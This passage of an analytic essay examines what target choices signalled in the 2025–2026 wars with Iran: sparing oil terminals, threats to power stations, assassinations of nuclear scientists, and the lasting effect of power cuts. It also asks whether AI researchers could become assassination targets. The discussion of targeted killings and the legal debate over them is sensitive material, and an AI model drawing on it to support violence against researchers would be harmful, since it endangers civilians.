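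American restraint was much weaker evidence of limited aims because Israel was fighting too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Iran initially put the probability that Washington's aims were limited at 0.5, and thought that a United States with limited aims would spare Iran's leaders with probability 0.9. If the United States had been fighting alone, and would have spared them on the first night with probability 0.2 if it wanted to overthrow the regime, seeing them spared would have raised Iran's belief in limited aims to 0.82. But Israel was already trying to kill those leaders, so an American government that wanted them dead could leave the work to Israel. If that raises the 0.2 to 0.7, Iran's belief rises only to 0.56. The same problem arises whenever allies can divide a target list between them.

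Iranian statements after the war suggest that Tehran did not see the American raid as a separate, limited operation. Eisenstadt cites a television appearance in which Ali Larijani, an adviser to Khamenei, said the United States had bombed the nuclear sites to force Iran to surrender. Iranian officials also said that Israel had failed to topple the government and had needed American help. These claims were useful propaganda, since surviving an attempted overthrow sounds like a victory, but they are also consistent with Tehran believing that Washington had intervened to rescue a campaign with unlimited aims.

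Trump's intervention on 24 June was harder for Iran to dismiss because he publicly held Israel back when its aircraft were already in the air. This was good evidence that he wanted the war to end, but it also suggested that Washington could have prevented earlier Israeli attacks, such as the one on Evin Prison the day before, and had chosen not to.

### Eight months later

Neither Israel nor Iran expected the ceasefire to settle much. In October, Geranmayeh (2025) wrote in *Israel and Iran on the Brink* that both were preparing for more fighting. In December, Trump threatened to destroy whatever Iran rebuilt. In January, after mass protests broke out in Iran, he promised to come to the protesters' rescue if the government killed any of them, and then called for new leadership in Iran.

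On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran together, killing Khamenei and dozens of other officials. American officers said they struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Trump told Iranians to "take over your government" when the bombing was finished. On 2 March, according to the Department of War transcript, Hegseth denied that it was a "so-called regime-change war", though this time the choice of targets contradicted him, and he added, "but the regime sure did change".

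American aims in June were probably limited and expanded later. The February attack does not prove that the United States had secretly wanted to overthrow the Iranian government in June. Trump had passed up a chance to join the hunt for Khamenei, stopped after one night and restrained Israel. The protests and Iran's efforts to rebuild its missile forces came later and could have changed his mind. The June war had also made a larger attack much easier because Iran could no longer defend its airspace, just as the Israeli raid of October 2024 had made the June strikes easier.

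Iran's two responses to American attacks are some of the best available evidence that target choice affects retaliation. After the raid on three nuclear sites, Iran gave warning and fired 14 missiles at one base. Sherman reports that Iran struck American embassies and several Arab states after the attack that killed its leader. The comparison is imperfect, because the second attack was far larger and Araghchi had warned in January that Iran would fire back "with everything we have" if attacked again. Iran had also learned that its restraint in June had delayed another attack by only eight months.

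## What did sparing energy sites achieve in the 2026 Iran war?

The attack of 28 February 2026 gave Iran very strong evidence that its enemies wanted to overthrow its government. Israeli aircraft hit three gatherings of senior officials within half a minute, killing Khamenei. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American forces in the Middle East, said it had orders to "dismantle the Iranian regime's security apparatus". Messages sent through a hacked prayer app urged Iranian soldiers to defect. On 6 March Trump wrote that there would be no deal except "UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER".

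Two weeks into the war, the United States bombed the island that handles most of Iran's oil exports but spared its oil terminal. For the rest of the year, it threatened Iran's energy industry far more often than it attacked it.

### Restraint after a strike on the leadership

Sparing an oil terminal could do little to change Iran's view of American aims after the leader's death. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran's surviving leaders put the probability of limited aims at 0.1. An attacker with limited aims might spare the terminal with probability 0.9, and one seeking overthrow with probability 0.8. Seeing the terminal spared would then raise the leaders' estimate only from 0.10 to 0.11.

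There were good reasons to set the second figure high, since an intact terminal would suit two plans. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, asked Trump and Netanyahu to spare civilian infrastructure because Iranians would need it to rebuild the country. On 29 March Trump said he would prefer to "take the oil in Iran" and suggested seizing the island.

The killings also made it less clear who in Iran could comply with an American demand. On 7 March President Pezeshkian apologised to neighbouring countries for Iranian attacks, which he blamed on miscommunication in the ranks. He said Iran would stop attacking them unless American attacks came from their territory, but the attacks continued. Iranian forces were following a decentralised plan, and the president seemed to have little control over the Revolutionary Guards. American planners had the same worry in the 1970s when considering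 whether to spare the Soviet command.

### The raid on Kharg Island

Iran retaliated for the opening attack within three hours by firing missiles at Israel and several Gulf states. Over the next few days its drones shut a Saudi refinery, and an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates caught fire. Iran also blocked most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf that had carried about a fifth of the world's oil.

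The United States and Israel disagreed about energy targets early in the war. On 7 March Israel bombed fuel depots in and around Tehran, saying that Iran's armed forces used them. US officials objected because they feared the fires would rally Iranians behind their government.

Kharg Island lies about 32 kilometres off the Iranian coast and handles up to 90% of Iran's oil exports. On 13 March, American aircraft bombed it for nearly two hours. CENTCOM said they hit more than 90 military sites, including stores of naval mines and missile bunkers. The Iranian news agency Fars listed air defences, a naval base, an airport control tower and a helicopter hangar as targets.

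Trump said he had spared the oil facilities "for reasons of decency", but would "immediately reconsider this decision" if Iran kept interfering with ships in the strait. The threat contradicts the explanation, since someone who thought it indecent to destroy the terminal would not threaten to destroy it later. The threat also made the terminal an unusually clear hostage target, because the United States had just shown it could hit anything on the island and had publicly stated what Iran must do to keep the terminal safe.

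Iran agreed that the bombs had missed the oil facilities, and satellite images taken days later showed three tankers moored there. But Iran did not reopen the strait. Its armed forces threatened to turn the energy facilities of companies working with the United States into "a pile of ashes" if the Americans attacked the terminal. Iran could thus make the same kind of threat as the United States, and many of the facilities it threatened were in countries that had not joined the attack. Trump asked NATO countries and China to help reopen the strait, and they refused. On 19 March the United States began an air campaign against Iranian boats and drones in the strait, which it would hardly have needed if the threat to Kharg had persuaded Iran to reopen it.

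Iran had a strong reason to refuse. Closing the strait was its best way to hurt the United States, and reopening it would have meant giving that up to an enemy that demanded surrender and could still bomb the terminal the following week. On 17 March Israel killed Ali Larijani, one of the most senior officials left, which showed that the campaign against Iran's leaders was continuing.

### South Pars and Ras Laffan

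The limit on energy targets lasted five days after the Kharg raid. On 18 March Israel bombed South Pars, Iran's part of a gas field it shares with Qatar, and the refineries on the nearby coast. South Pars supplies up to 70% of Iran's gas, which the country needs for heating and electricity. The attack affected about 12% of national gas production and stopped two refineries. Israel wanted to cut the Revolutionary Guards' income, and American officials had approved the attack as a message about the closure of Hormuz.

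Trump first denied knowing about the attack, and later said he had known and had told Israel not to do it. Netanyahu said Israel had acted alone. Iran could not tell from these statements whether the United States had abandoned the restraint it had shown at Kharg.

Iran responded to Israel's attack on South Pars by striking energy sites too. It told people to leave five named energy complexes in Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar, and on the same day its missiles caused extensive damage at Ras Laffan, Qatar's gas export centre and the largest of its kind in the world. A refinery in Haifa was hit the next day. In Qatar, Iran was punishing a country that had condemned the South Pars attack. But Qatar could complain to Washington, and Gulf governments did ask the Trump administration for an explanation.

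Trump soon said he wanted no more attacks on Iranian energy sites, but he also threatened to blow up all of South Pars if Iran attacked Qatar again. The threat to Kharg had not opened the strait in five days, while the United States promised restraint almost immediately after Iran attacked Ras Laffan.

### The threats to power stations

The promise did not last. Within days Trump gave Iran 48 hours to open Hormuz or lose its power stations. Iran replied that it would close the strait completely and attack energy and desalination plants across the region. The Gulf states depend heavily on desalinated seawater for drinking. Halfway through the deadline Trump postponed the attack for five days, saying that talks were under way, which Iran denied. The United States and Israel had launched the war during negotiations and had deliberately led Iran to think no attack was close, so Iranian officials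 had reason to distrust a pause for talks.

On 30 March Trump widened the threat to include all of Iran's power stations, its oil wells, Kharg and possibly its desalination plants. On 2 April American aircraft destroyed a large bridge between Tehran and Karaj, reportedly killing eight people. Four days later Israel attacked the petrochemical plant at South Pars and said 85% of Iran's petrochemical exports had stopped. On 7 April the United States struck Kharg again. Iran said it would no longer hold back from attacking the region's oil facilities, and Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight".

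That evening both governments accepted a two-week ceasefire that Pakistan had arranged, and Iran agreed to reopen the strait. This is the best evidence that threatening Iran's infrastructure worked, because Iran had refused similar demands for weeks and then agreed hours before the deadline.

But Trump had also shifted his position, calling Iran's ten-point proposal, which included an end to sanctions and payment of war damages, a "workable basis on which to negotiate". The Financial Times reported that Washington had pushed Pakistan to broker a temporary truce. A leaked American intelligence report concluded that Iran still had 70% of its missiles and launchers, so each side could still do great harm to the other's friends.

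The strait barely reopened. On 8 April Israel killed at least 357 people in Lebanon. Iran and Pakistan believed the ceasefire covered Lebanon, but Israel and the United States did not. Iran stopped the ships again. According to one report, it had also lost track of some of its mines, in which case it could not have fully complied.

Just after the ceasefire announcement, someone bombed an Iranian refinery on Lavan Island. Nobody claimed the attack, and Iran had no way of knowing that night whether the Americans had broken their word. Iran kept firing at the Gulf states. It later emerged that the United Arab Emirates had secretly carried out the bombing.

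### A blockade in place of bombs

After peace talks failed, the United States began blockading Iranian ports on 13 April. The blockade targeted the same income as a raid on Kharg would have, but it left the terminal standing. Iran could store about 13 days of oil before it would have to shut down wells, and an analyst estimated its lost trade at $435 million a day.

Iran kept its own restrictions on the strait for another two months. On 17 June, Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum to end the war, under which Iran would reopen Hormuz and the United States would lift its blockade. This exchange of measures already in force did more to open the strait than any of the threats to bomb energy sites, though bombing, sanctions and economic exhaustion may also have influenced Iran by then.

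The memorandum was also better evidence of American aims than the terminal's survival. Trump had demanded unconditional surrender in March, but in June he and the president of the same Islamic Republic signed the memorandum, which set aside 60 days to negotiate a final deal. An attacker still determined to overthrow the government would have been less likely to sign it.

### The attacks from June to November

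Most later attacks on Iran were replies to particular incidents, and the attackers chose mainly military targets.

| Date (2026) | Attack on Iran | Attacker's stated reason | Iran's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June | Israel hit air defences and a petrochemical plant | Iranian missiles fired at northern Israel | Attacked Haifa, then stopped the next day |
| 26–27 June | United States hit missile and drone stores and coastal radars | Attack on a cargo ship | Attacked American targets in the Gulf |
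| 7–8 July | United States hit about 80 targets | Attacks on three commercial ships | Attacked American and allied bases |
| Mid-July | United States hit launch sites, air defences, command centres and bridges | Weakening Iran's ability to attack ships | Attacked bases in Jordan and a power and desalination plant in Kuwait |
| Early September | United States hit state-owned tankers and Revolutionary Guard sites | "Tanker for tanker" | Attacked more tankers and bases in Jordan |
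| 17 November | United States hit a missile launch site on Qeshm Island | Drone attack on an American radar in Bahrain | Sent drones at a base in Kuwait |

The late-June strikes were the most closely matched to the offence. CENTCOM called them a response to "unwarranted aggression against commercial shipping", according to Al-Monitor's *US and Iran trade strikes putting new strain on Mideast ceasefire* (2026). They hit coastal radars and stores of missiles and drones, which a country would use to attack ships, and left power stations and oil terminals alone. Al-Monitor's *Iran says US violated peace deal as both sides trade fire* (2026) reported that Iran still accused Washington of violating the peace deal and hit back. But the exchange stopped within days. It began on a Thursday, and by Sunday the two governments had agreed to end it and hold talks, according to the Irish Times' *US and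 Iran agree to stop attacking each other* (2026).

Strikes on a narrow list of targets can still cause wider damage. Earlier in June, after an Iranian drone reportedly brought down an American helicopter, the United States carried out what it called self-defence strikes. One strike damaged water tanks in the town of Sirik, and Iran said 20,000 people lost their drinking water.

The June truce lasted ten days. In early July Iran attacked three more ships, reportedly because hardliners defied the leaders who had made the agreement. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) describes two rounds of retaliatory American strikes. If the report about the hardliners is right, the attackers were the people least interested in protecting the deal, and threatening Iran's oil income could influence them only if somebody in Tehran could make them stop.

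By then, Washington's stated demands had become quite narrow. On 10 July Trump declared the ceasefire over but agreed to continue talks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump* (2026). Two days later, The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026) reported that the United States wanted Iran to pledge publicly not to attack ships and to open the strait without tolls. American forces still expanded their target list, attacked for 13 nights in a row and restored the blockade.

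### Bridges in Iran and a water plant in Kuwait

In mid-July the exchange spread to civilian infrastructure. American aircraft struck bridges in Iran. The attack on one at Bandar Khamir, near the strait, killed a truck driver. Iran hit a power and desalination plant in Kuwait.

The two governments may have disagreed about which limit had been crossed. Washington could see a bridge as a military supply route, and it had already destroyed a much bigger one in April. Trump had threatened bridges and power stations together that month, so Iran could take the new strikes as the start of the attack on infrastructure he had promised. Iran had warned in March that it would answer such an attack by hitting the region's water and power. To Kuwait, a desert country, a plant that supplies drinking water was far more valuable than a road bridge.

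By Schelling's reasoning, an attacker should spare a whole class of target. "Infrastructure" is a poor choice of class because it includes bridges, ports, refineries and waterworks, and the two sides can easily disagree about which of these belong together. "Power stations" would have been a clearer category. The United States never carried out the general attack on Iran's power stations that Trump had threatened since March, although its targets in July included Darkhovin, an unfinished nuclear power plant.

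### The attack that Trump called off

Both sides paused in late July. An Iranian official said on 26 July that Iran would hold its fire as long as the United States did, and the American ambassador to the United Nations said the pause left room for diplomacy. The pause lasted six days. The United States then struck again after Jordan foiled an Iranian attack.

At the end of the month the United States and Israel were planning to hit Iran's energy infrastructure as early as that weekend but had made no final decision, according to CBS News' *U.S., Israel preparing to bombard energy-related targets in Iran, sources say*. On 2 August Trump said they had called off the attack because Iran had asked for more time to make a deal. He said it would have been the largest American operation since the Second World War. Iran's armed forces called his account of the request a lie.

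If Trump was telling the truth, this was a second case in which the threat to energy sites won at least a request to negotiate. But he may have held back for other reasons. Qatar was trying to prevent the attack, and the Saudi crown prince had told Washington he was worried about it. The United States was also short of interceptor missiles to defend its bases and allies. Figures from CSIS suggest it used about 65% of its 2,330 Patriot interceptors between February and July. Attacking Iran's energy sites would probably have brought another wave of missiles against the Gulf states' energy sites, with fewer interceptors left to stop them. The shortage reportedly helped persuade Trump to hold back.

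Iran did not reopen the strait in return. In August its Supreme National Security Council demanded that the United States first lift the blockade, withdraw its troops, remove all sanctions and pay for the damage from both wars.

### Tankers and the autumn stalemate

In September, the United States began attacking Iran's oil business more narrowly. Under its "tanker for tanker" policy, it hit ships belonging to the National Iranian Oil Company when Iran attacked shipping. In two later incidents, it destroyed eight Iranian tankers after missile attacks on US warships. Matching ships with ships made the reason for each attack easy to recognise, but it did not protect shipping, and Iran responded by hitting more tankers.

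The Gulf's energy sites also remained at risk. In mid-September, drones from Iraq forced Saudi Arabia to close its main pipeline for exporting oil that bypasses the Strait of Hormuz. Trump said Iran was probably responsible. The United States sent one Patriot battery to protect a Saudi oil facility and another to protect a Qatari gas facility.

On 8 October Trump said American forces would not resume attacks before the congressional elections on 3 November. Iran attacked at least 12 ships between 11 and 16 October. The American strikes in November were small and mostly hit Qeshm Island. After one of them, an Iranian official said there was no damage to critical infrastructure. Even so, shipping through the strait in mid-November was about 65% below its prewar level, and 17 tankers were hit between 1 and 29 November.

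By early December the roles had partly reversed. Iran was threatening to stop all oil exports from the Gulf countries unless the United States ended its blockade, and Trump said he was no longer seeking a peace treaty.

### Was it the oil price?

The price of oil explains much of the American restraint at Kharg. On the day of the raid, Washington also suspended restrictions on the sale of Russian oil to relieve the war's effect on the economy. It would have made little sense to destroy the terminal that handled nearly all of Iran's oil exports at the same time. When Israel bombed South Pars five days later, oil rose from $103 to $108 a barrel. Expensive fuel was also a political danger for Trump, whose party lost both houses of Congress in November, partly because of the war and the economy.

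But the blockade is hard to explain if Washington simply wanted to keep Iranian oil on the market. CENTCOM's commander said that by mid-October the blockade had stopped Iran from exporting $25 billion worth of crude. The United States was willing to keep that oil off the market, at least for a time.

The likely reaction to a raid on the terminal explains the difference. A blockade can end on the day of an agreement, and Iran responded to it mainly by restricting ships. Bombing the terminal could have kept Iranian oil off the market for much longer and might have led Iran to attack Saudi, Emirati and Qatari facilities, which together supply far more of the world's oil and gas than Iran does. Oil prices therefore restrained Washington largely because Iran could push them higher. Iranian leaders could reasonably conclude that the United States would hold back while fuel was expensive and interceptors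 were scarce, whatever it intended for their government.

Iran's threats against energy sites seem to have worked better than American ones, though neither side's threats worked reliably. Iran mostly wanted the United States not to launch a large attack, while Washington wanted Iran to publicly give up control of a strait it had already closed. Schelling thought demands like Washington's were usually harder to enforce, because the side that gives in has to be seen changing course.

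## What does killing scientists say about an attacker's aims?

An attacker who kills nuclear scientists seems to want the capability gone for good. Iran could eventually have rebuilt the power stations and oil terminals that Washington threatened for most of 2026, but a country can't bring back a dead physicist. Meir Dagan, who ran Mossad until early 2011, thought bombing had a weakness because it destroys centrifuges but leaves the people who built them, and they will build the next ones faster. He said in remarks quoted by Iran Times that nuclear knowledge "remains in the brains of people".

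Killing scientists can still serve a limited aim if the attacker wants only to keep its enemy from having a nuclear weapon. Much depends on what the victims knew. A designer of nuclear detonators has skills with few uses outside weapons, but a professor who trains a country's physicists also supports its hospitals and industry. Killing many such professors would suggest that the attacker wants to keep the whole country weak, which is close to wanting its permanent subordination.

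### A few deaths in place of a war

Dagan believed that killing a few important people could make a war unnecessary. Mossad identified 15 key Iranian scientists and killed six, according to the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman's history of the agency, which Open's *Assassination or War?* draws on. Dagan called such killings "a lot more moral" than a large attack, which would kill many soldiers and civilians and might not destroy the nuclear sites.

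Killing six people while leaving the enemy's cities and army alone seems to fit a narrow aim. It would also suit a government that wants far more but isn't ready for war, because secret killings require few resources and are easy to deny. *Overview* (Tobey, 2020; first published in 2012) describes such killings as acts of desperation by states that fear for their survival and see no diplomatic or military alternative.

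His main historical case is an American plot against Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist. In December 1944 an American intelligence officer, Moe Berg, attended Heisenberg's lecture in Zurich with a pistol in his pocket. Berg had orders to put Heisenberg out of action if he gave any sign that a German atomic bomb was close. Heisenberg gave no such sign, and Berg let him live. The plot had one carefully chosen target even though the Allies were demanding Germany's unconditional surrender.

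### The German rocket experts in Egypt

Israel's campaigns against Egyptian rockets and Iranian nuclear weapons differed greatly in scale and openness.

| Campaign | Deaths | Israel's public position at the time | Wider fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1962–63 | One German rocket expert and five Egyptian workers | Denied violence and claimed "peaceful persuasion" | None |
| Iran, 2010–20 | Five scientists | Did not acknowledge the killings | Sabotage, but no open war |
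| Iran, June 2025 | 11 scientists named by Israel, and up to eight other specialists named in the media | Claimed the killings at once | Twelve days of war |

About 35 German scientists and technicians worked on Egypt's rockets, some of them veterans of the Nazi missile programme. According to The Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic*, an extract from Bergman's book, Mossad obtained an order in August 1962 for materials to build 900 missiles. It also learned that the guidance systems barely worked. Mossad's director, Isser Harel, concluded that the project would collapse without the Germans and planned to kidnap or kill them. His agents abducted Heinz Krug, who ran the project's supply company in Munich, questioned him for months and then shot him.

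The campaign ended in scandal after Swiss police arrested two agents for threatening the daughter of another German expert. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion stopped the attacks, and Harel resigned. Harel's successor thought Harel had exaggerated the danger. Airminded's *The Israeli rocket scare of 1963* summarises a historian's view that Harel gave the press an exaggerated account of the rockets to distract from the exposed campaign.

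West Germany meanwhile offered the scientists jobs at home. Nearly all accepted, "perhaps in fear for their lives", writes Bergman, quoted in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles*. Nobody can separate the effect of the threats from that of the job offers. The scientists were also foreigners on contract, who could leave Egypt far more easily than an Iranian scientist could leave Iran. Egypt's own rocket programme had stalled by 1967, but the Soviet Union supplied Egypt with Scud missiles.

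### Iran from 2010 to 2020

Attackers killed four Iranian scientists between January 2010 and January 2012 and wounded a fifth, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani. In November 2020 a remotely operated machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's nuclear-weapons work. Some counts also include less certain cases, such as a physicist who died in 2007, reportedly of gas poisoning. Israeli officials later told ProPublica that the killings of 2010–12 were meant to remove expertise and discourage promising scientists from working on the bomb.

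Syria could play down the loss of its reactor, but these men died on or near public roads, and Iran displayed the wrecked cars of four of them at a Tehran museum. Kennedy (2022), in *Do Assassinations Serve Little Purpose Other than to Communicate Resolve?*, uses the term "implausible deniability" for killings that nobody admits to but everyone can attribute. Such killings show the attacker's determination without revealing its aims.

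Iran did not go to war over the killings. In 2011 its ambassador to the IAEA said Iran would not retaliate. In February 2012 a bomb wounded an Israeli diplomat's wife in Delhi, and Israel blamed Iran, which denied involvement. Iran hanged a man for the first killing. Another suspect, whom the authorities later cleared, said interrogators had tortured him into confessing.

The killings also damaged relations with the inspectors. In September 2011 Abbasi-Davani, by then head of Iran's atomic energy agency, complained to the IAEA that international sanctions documents had listed the victims' names and addresses. He urged the IAEA to "clear its name". Tobey points out that inspectors need to know who does what in a nuclear programme, and a government can now object that naming its scientists puts them in danger.

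Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20% and an end to the more intrusive inspections unless sanctions were eased. Iran carried out both measures early in 2021. Lawmakers were already working on the bill before the killing, which probably sped it up more than it caused it. George Perkovich, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, urged Iran's leaders not to react as the assassins wanted and to explore reviving the 2015 nuclear agreement with the incoming Biden administration. His advice suggests that the killing may also have been meant to prevent a new deal, an aim it could have served even if Fakhrizadeh's work no longer mattered much.

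### The killings of June 2025

In June 2025 Israel combined the two methods that Dagan had treated as alternatives. On the first night of the war it killed nine senior nuclear scientists in their homes. The Israeli military immediately called them "key factors in the development of Iranian nuclear weapons".

The Iranian nuclear scientists Israel targeted were much the same people an attacker would have chosen if it wanted only to prevent an Iranian bomb. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, all 11 on Israel's list had worked for or with SPND, the defence organisation that inherited the Amad Plan. Six were experts in explosives or in setting them off at many points at once. Four knew how to make the device that starts the chain reaction.

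But several of the scientists had other roles. Abbasi-Davani, who died that night, had sat in parliament and run for president. Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi led one of the country's largest university systems. Israel also killed many of the scientists' relatives, including 11 who died with one scientist in his father's house on the last day of the war. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* adds that Israel struck two universities tied to the nuclear programme and a building thought to hold a copy of its weapons archive. Israel also used social media to threaten other scientists with death if they worked on nuclear weapons.

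The scientists' deaths alone should have changed Iran's view of Israel's aims only slightly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker with limited aims would kill scientists with probability 0.6 and one seeking overthrow with probability 0.7. Iran's belief in limited aims would then fall from 0.5 to 0.46. The strikes on the generals, the broadcaster and the prison were much better evidence of wider aims.

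Iran's response to the scientists' deaths is hard to separate from the rest of its missile fire. On 15 June a missile wrecked laboratories at Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science, and some researchers there saw the strike as revenge. After the war Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, though the bombing of its nuclear sites was reason enough for that without the killings.

### How much time did the killings buy?

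Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, by the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, draws on nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists. They conclude that such attacks may delay a nuclear programme but are unlikely to end it, and may make the targeted country want the weapon more.

A nuclear programme needs hundreds of key people, so a state can usually replace individuals. Tobey doubts that losing several of them would stop a country advanced enough to build a bomb. The attacker also has to guess whose skills the programme will need next. American physicists who had studied with Heisenberg, for example, overestimated his role in the German project. In a mature programme, the engineers and technicians may matter more than a famous professor.

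The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching* makes the opposite case. It reports an Israeli intelligence estimate that possibly fewer than 40 people knew how to turn enriched uranium into a working weapon. The 11 named victims of Israel's attacks were 60 years old on average, and they had learned by doing secret work they could not publish. The Institute for Science and International Security likewise expects a much slower recovery than after the earlier killings, because Israel killed so many experts at once, destroyed records and frightened possible recruits.

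Iran's statements after the June killings differ on how easily the scientists could be replaced. One official said hundreds of others could take their place. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five, admitted that filling the gap would take time.

The enormous growth of Iran's enrichment programme after 2010 is a poor measure of the killings' effect, because several of the victims worked on the weapon itself, where progress is much harder to see. SPND survived Fakhrizadeh's death and had a new head by February 2026, when air strikes killed him too. The deaths in 2025 may well have delayed a sophisticated bomb by years, though a cruder one would need fewer of the lost skills. Israel and the United States also bombed laboratories and enrichment plants in the same fortnight, so nobody can say how much of any delay came from the deaths.

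### May an attacker lawfully kill weapons scientists?

The law of armed conflict protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set out three tests for direct participation in 2009. The person's act must be likely to harm the enemy's military or people protected from attack, cause that harm directly, and be designed to help one side against the other.

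Most of the dispute is about whether scientists take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC says participation is direct only if the harm follows in a single causal step, which generally excludes scientific research and weapons design. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* cites this guidance for the view that scientists take part only indirectly. However, according to a footnote, some of the experts the ICRC consulted had doubts about extreme cases, such as nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War.

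Michael Schmitt, who took part in those meetings, asks instead how critical a person's work is to the use of force. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), he leaned towards finding the June killings lawful but said he lacked the facts to decide. An article in JUSTICE, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, argues that the SPND scientists lost their protection because they were using exceptional expertise to build nuclear weapons for use against Israel. In the Persian-language legal article *ترور هدفمند دانشمندان هسته‌ای در حملة اسرائیل علیه ایران*, Zarneshan calls Israel's interpretation expansive and one-sided, and notes that the IAEA had no conclusive evidence that Iran was diverting nuclear material to weapons.

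The ICRC's rule is easier to apply, because a test based on a scientist's importance depends on intelligence that only the attacker has seen. Israel's legal case for the 2010–20 killings is weaker still, since even Schmitt's argument assumes an armed conflict.

### AI researchers as a target class

No public evidence shows that any state has killed an AI researcher to stop an AI project. The Institute for Science and International Security lists one prominent AI expert among those killed in June 2025, but he was fatally injured when a building across from his home exploded, and Israel may not have been aiming at him. In June 2026 an Iranian AI researcher, Ali Ehsanian, died in Nice. *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported that the circumstances were not public, but *Mystery surrounds death of Iranian AI pioneer in France* (Press TV, 2026) described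 the death as part of a long Israeli campaign to "decapitate Iran's scientific progress".

Press TV's accusation shows that a government that has lost nuclear scientists can present the unexplained death of an AI researcher as part of an attack on all of its science. Press TV is a state broadcaster, and its accusation is not evidence of a killing.

Predictions about what killing AI researchers would achieve, or how their government would respond, rely on analogies with rocket and nuclear weapons programs. The analogies are weak in places because Iran's weapons designers worked in secret for the state, while AI researchers often work for private firms, publish many of their methods and take what they know to new employers. A small team may have unpublished experience of running the largest training projects, which would make it somewhat like the circle around Fakhrizadeh, but any estimate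 of how long a company would need to replace that team is a guess.

Killing a few researchers would probably delay the project very little, so an attacker who wanted a significant delay would have to attack a large part of a country's technical workforce, which medicine, business and science also rely on. The government could easily conclude that the attacker wanted to keep the country weak permanently. The dead would probably also include citizens of several other countries, and perhaps some of the attacker's own. Israel's attacks on German experts working on Egypt's rockets strained its relations with West Germany, which had no part in that dispute.

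The rule that protects all civilians also covers these researchers, so their legal protection doesn't rest on analogy. Someone improving a general-purpose model for a private company would not meet the ICRC's tests for losing that protection, and probably not Schmitt's either. An engineer adapting a model to select targets in a current war would be a harder case.

As AI systems do more of the research, an attacker would gain less by killing human researchers. A company that still had its model weights and enough chips could run more copies of its AI researchers, whereas Iran needed decades to train the scientists it lost. Automation might make a few people more valuable for a time, if each directed many AI systems. But an attacker worried that a rival would lose control of its AI would have a strong reason to spare these people, since they might be best able to notice a problem and stop it.

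### Recruitment, travel bans and arrest

A state can also deprive a rival of experts without killing them. West Germany did this by offering them jobs, and after the Soviet Union collapsed, an American programme helped move thousands of weapons scientists into civilian work. Hiring a rival's AI researchers would leave them free to return. But it would also strengthen the state that hired them, so the rival might suspect that state of trying to win the AI race, even if it claimed only to want to slow it.

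Travel bans do less damage, but a frightened government may see them as preparation for something worse. The UN Security Council put Abbasi-Davani on a sanctions list in 2007. In 2011, when he was running Iran's atomic energy agency, he suggested that the assassins had used such lists as a guide. Governments can also restrict their own experts. In 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly advised leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they feared the researchers would give away secrets or be detained.

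Arrest makes a person something like a hostage target, because the captor can still offer to release them. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at Washington's request. China detained two Canadians within days, and all three went home in September 2021. But custody is reversible only while the captor is willing to release the prisoner. Krug offered to return to Munich as an Israeli agent, but Harel had him shot because he might have gone to the police.

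## Is cutting power reversibly a more limited act than destroying it?

A country can often end a power cut without the attacker's agreement. Repair crews may restore power within hours if the attack only short-circuited some equipment, but if it destroyed a large transformer, which changes the voltage between power stations and their customers, the owner may wait years for a replacement.

The United States threatened a general attack on Iran's power stations in 2026 but never carried it out, so that war offers little evidence on whether cutting power reversibly is a more limited act than destroying it. Iraq in 1991, Serbia in 1999 and Caracas in January 2026 offer more evidence.

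### From hours to years

Power usually returns fastest when the equipment still works. After a Russian cyberattack in December 2015, more than 225,000 Ukrainians lost electricity for over six hours, according to *Unnamed officials tell NYT precise cyber op took out Venezuela's power grid* (2026). StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2000) gives similar times for Serbia, where workers had to clear conductive threads from transformer yards. Replacing destroyed equipment takes much longer. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* reports average waiting times for transformers in the United States, using data from the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie.

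| What has failed | Time to recover or replace | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the grid, with equipment intact | More than 6 hours | Ukraine, December 2015 |
| Transformer yards short-circuited by filaments | About 15 hours at first, about 4 later | Serbia, May 1999 |
| Switchgear, which routes power and isolates faults | 44 weeks | New American orders, 2025 |
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks | New American orders, 2025 |
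| Transformer connecting a generator to the grid | 144 weeks | New American orders, 2025 |
| Whole power station | Two years forecast, but 90% of capacity back by mid-1992 | Baghdad's main plant, after the 1991 war |

The longest waits have grown since then, mainly because new data centres need the same equipment. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints as lead times extend* (2026) reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity transformers, and The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives three to five years for the biggest. One broker, who was advertising his own services, told Power Magazine that there was no shortage and that he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the drawings.

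A utility may be able to restore power before a new transformer arrives by using a spare, sending power by another route or taking a transformer from a less important site. Otherwise it has to wait, and even the broker's 12 months is far longer than the hours or days within which a reversible effect can be undone.

### Iraq in 1991

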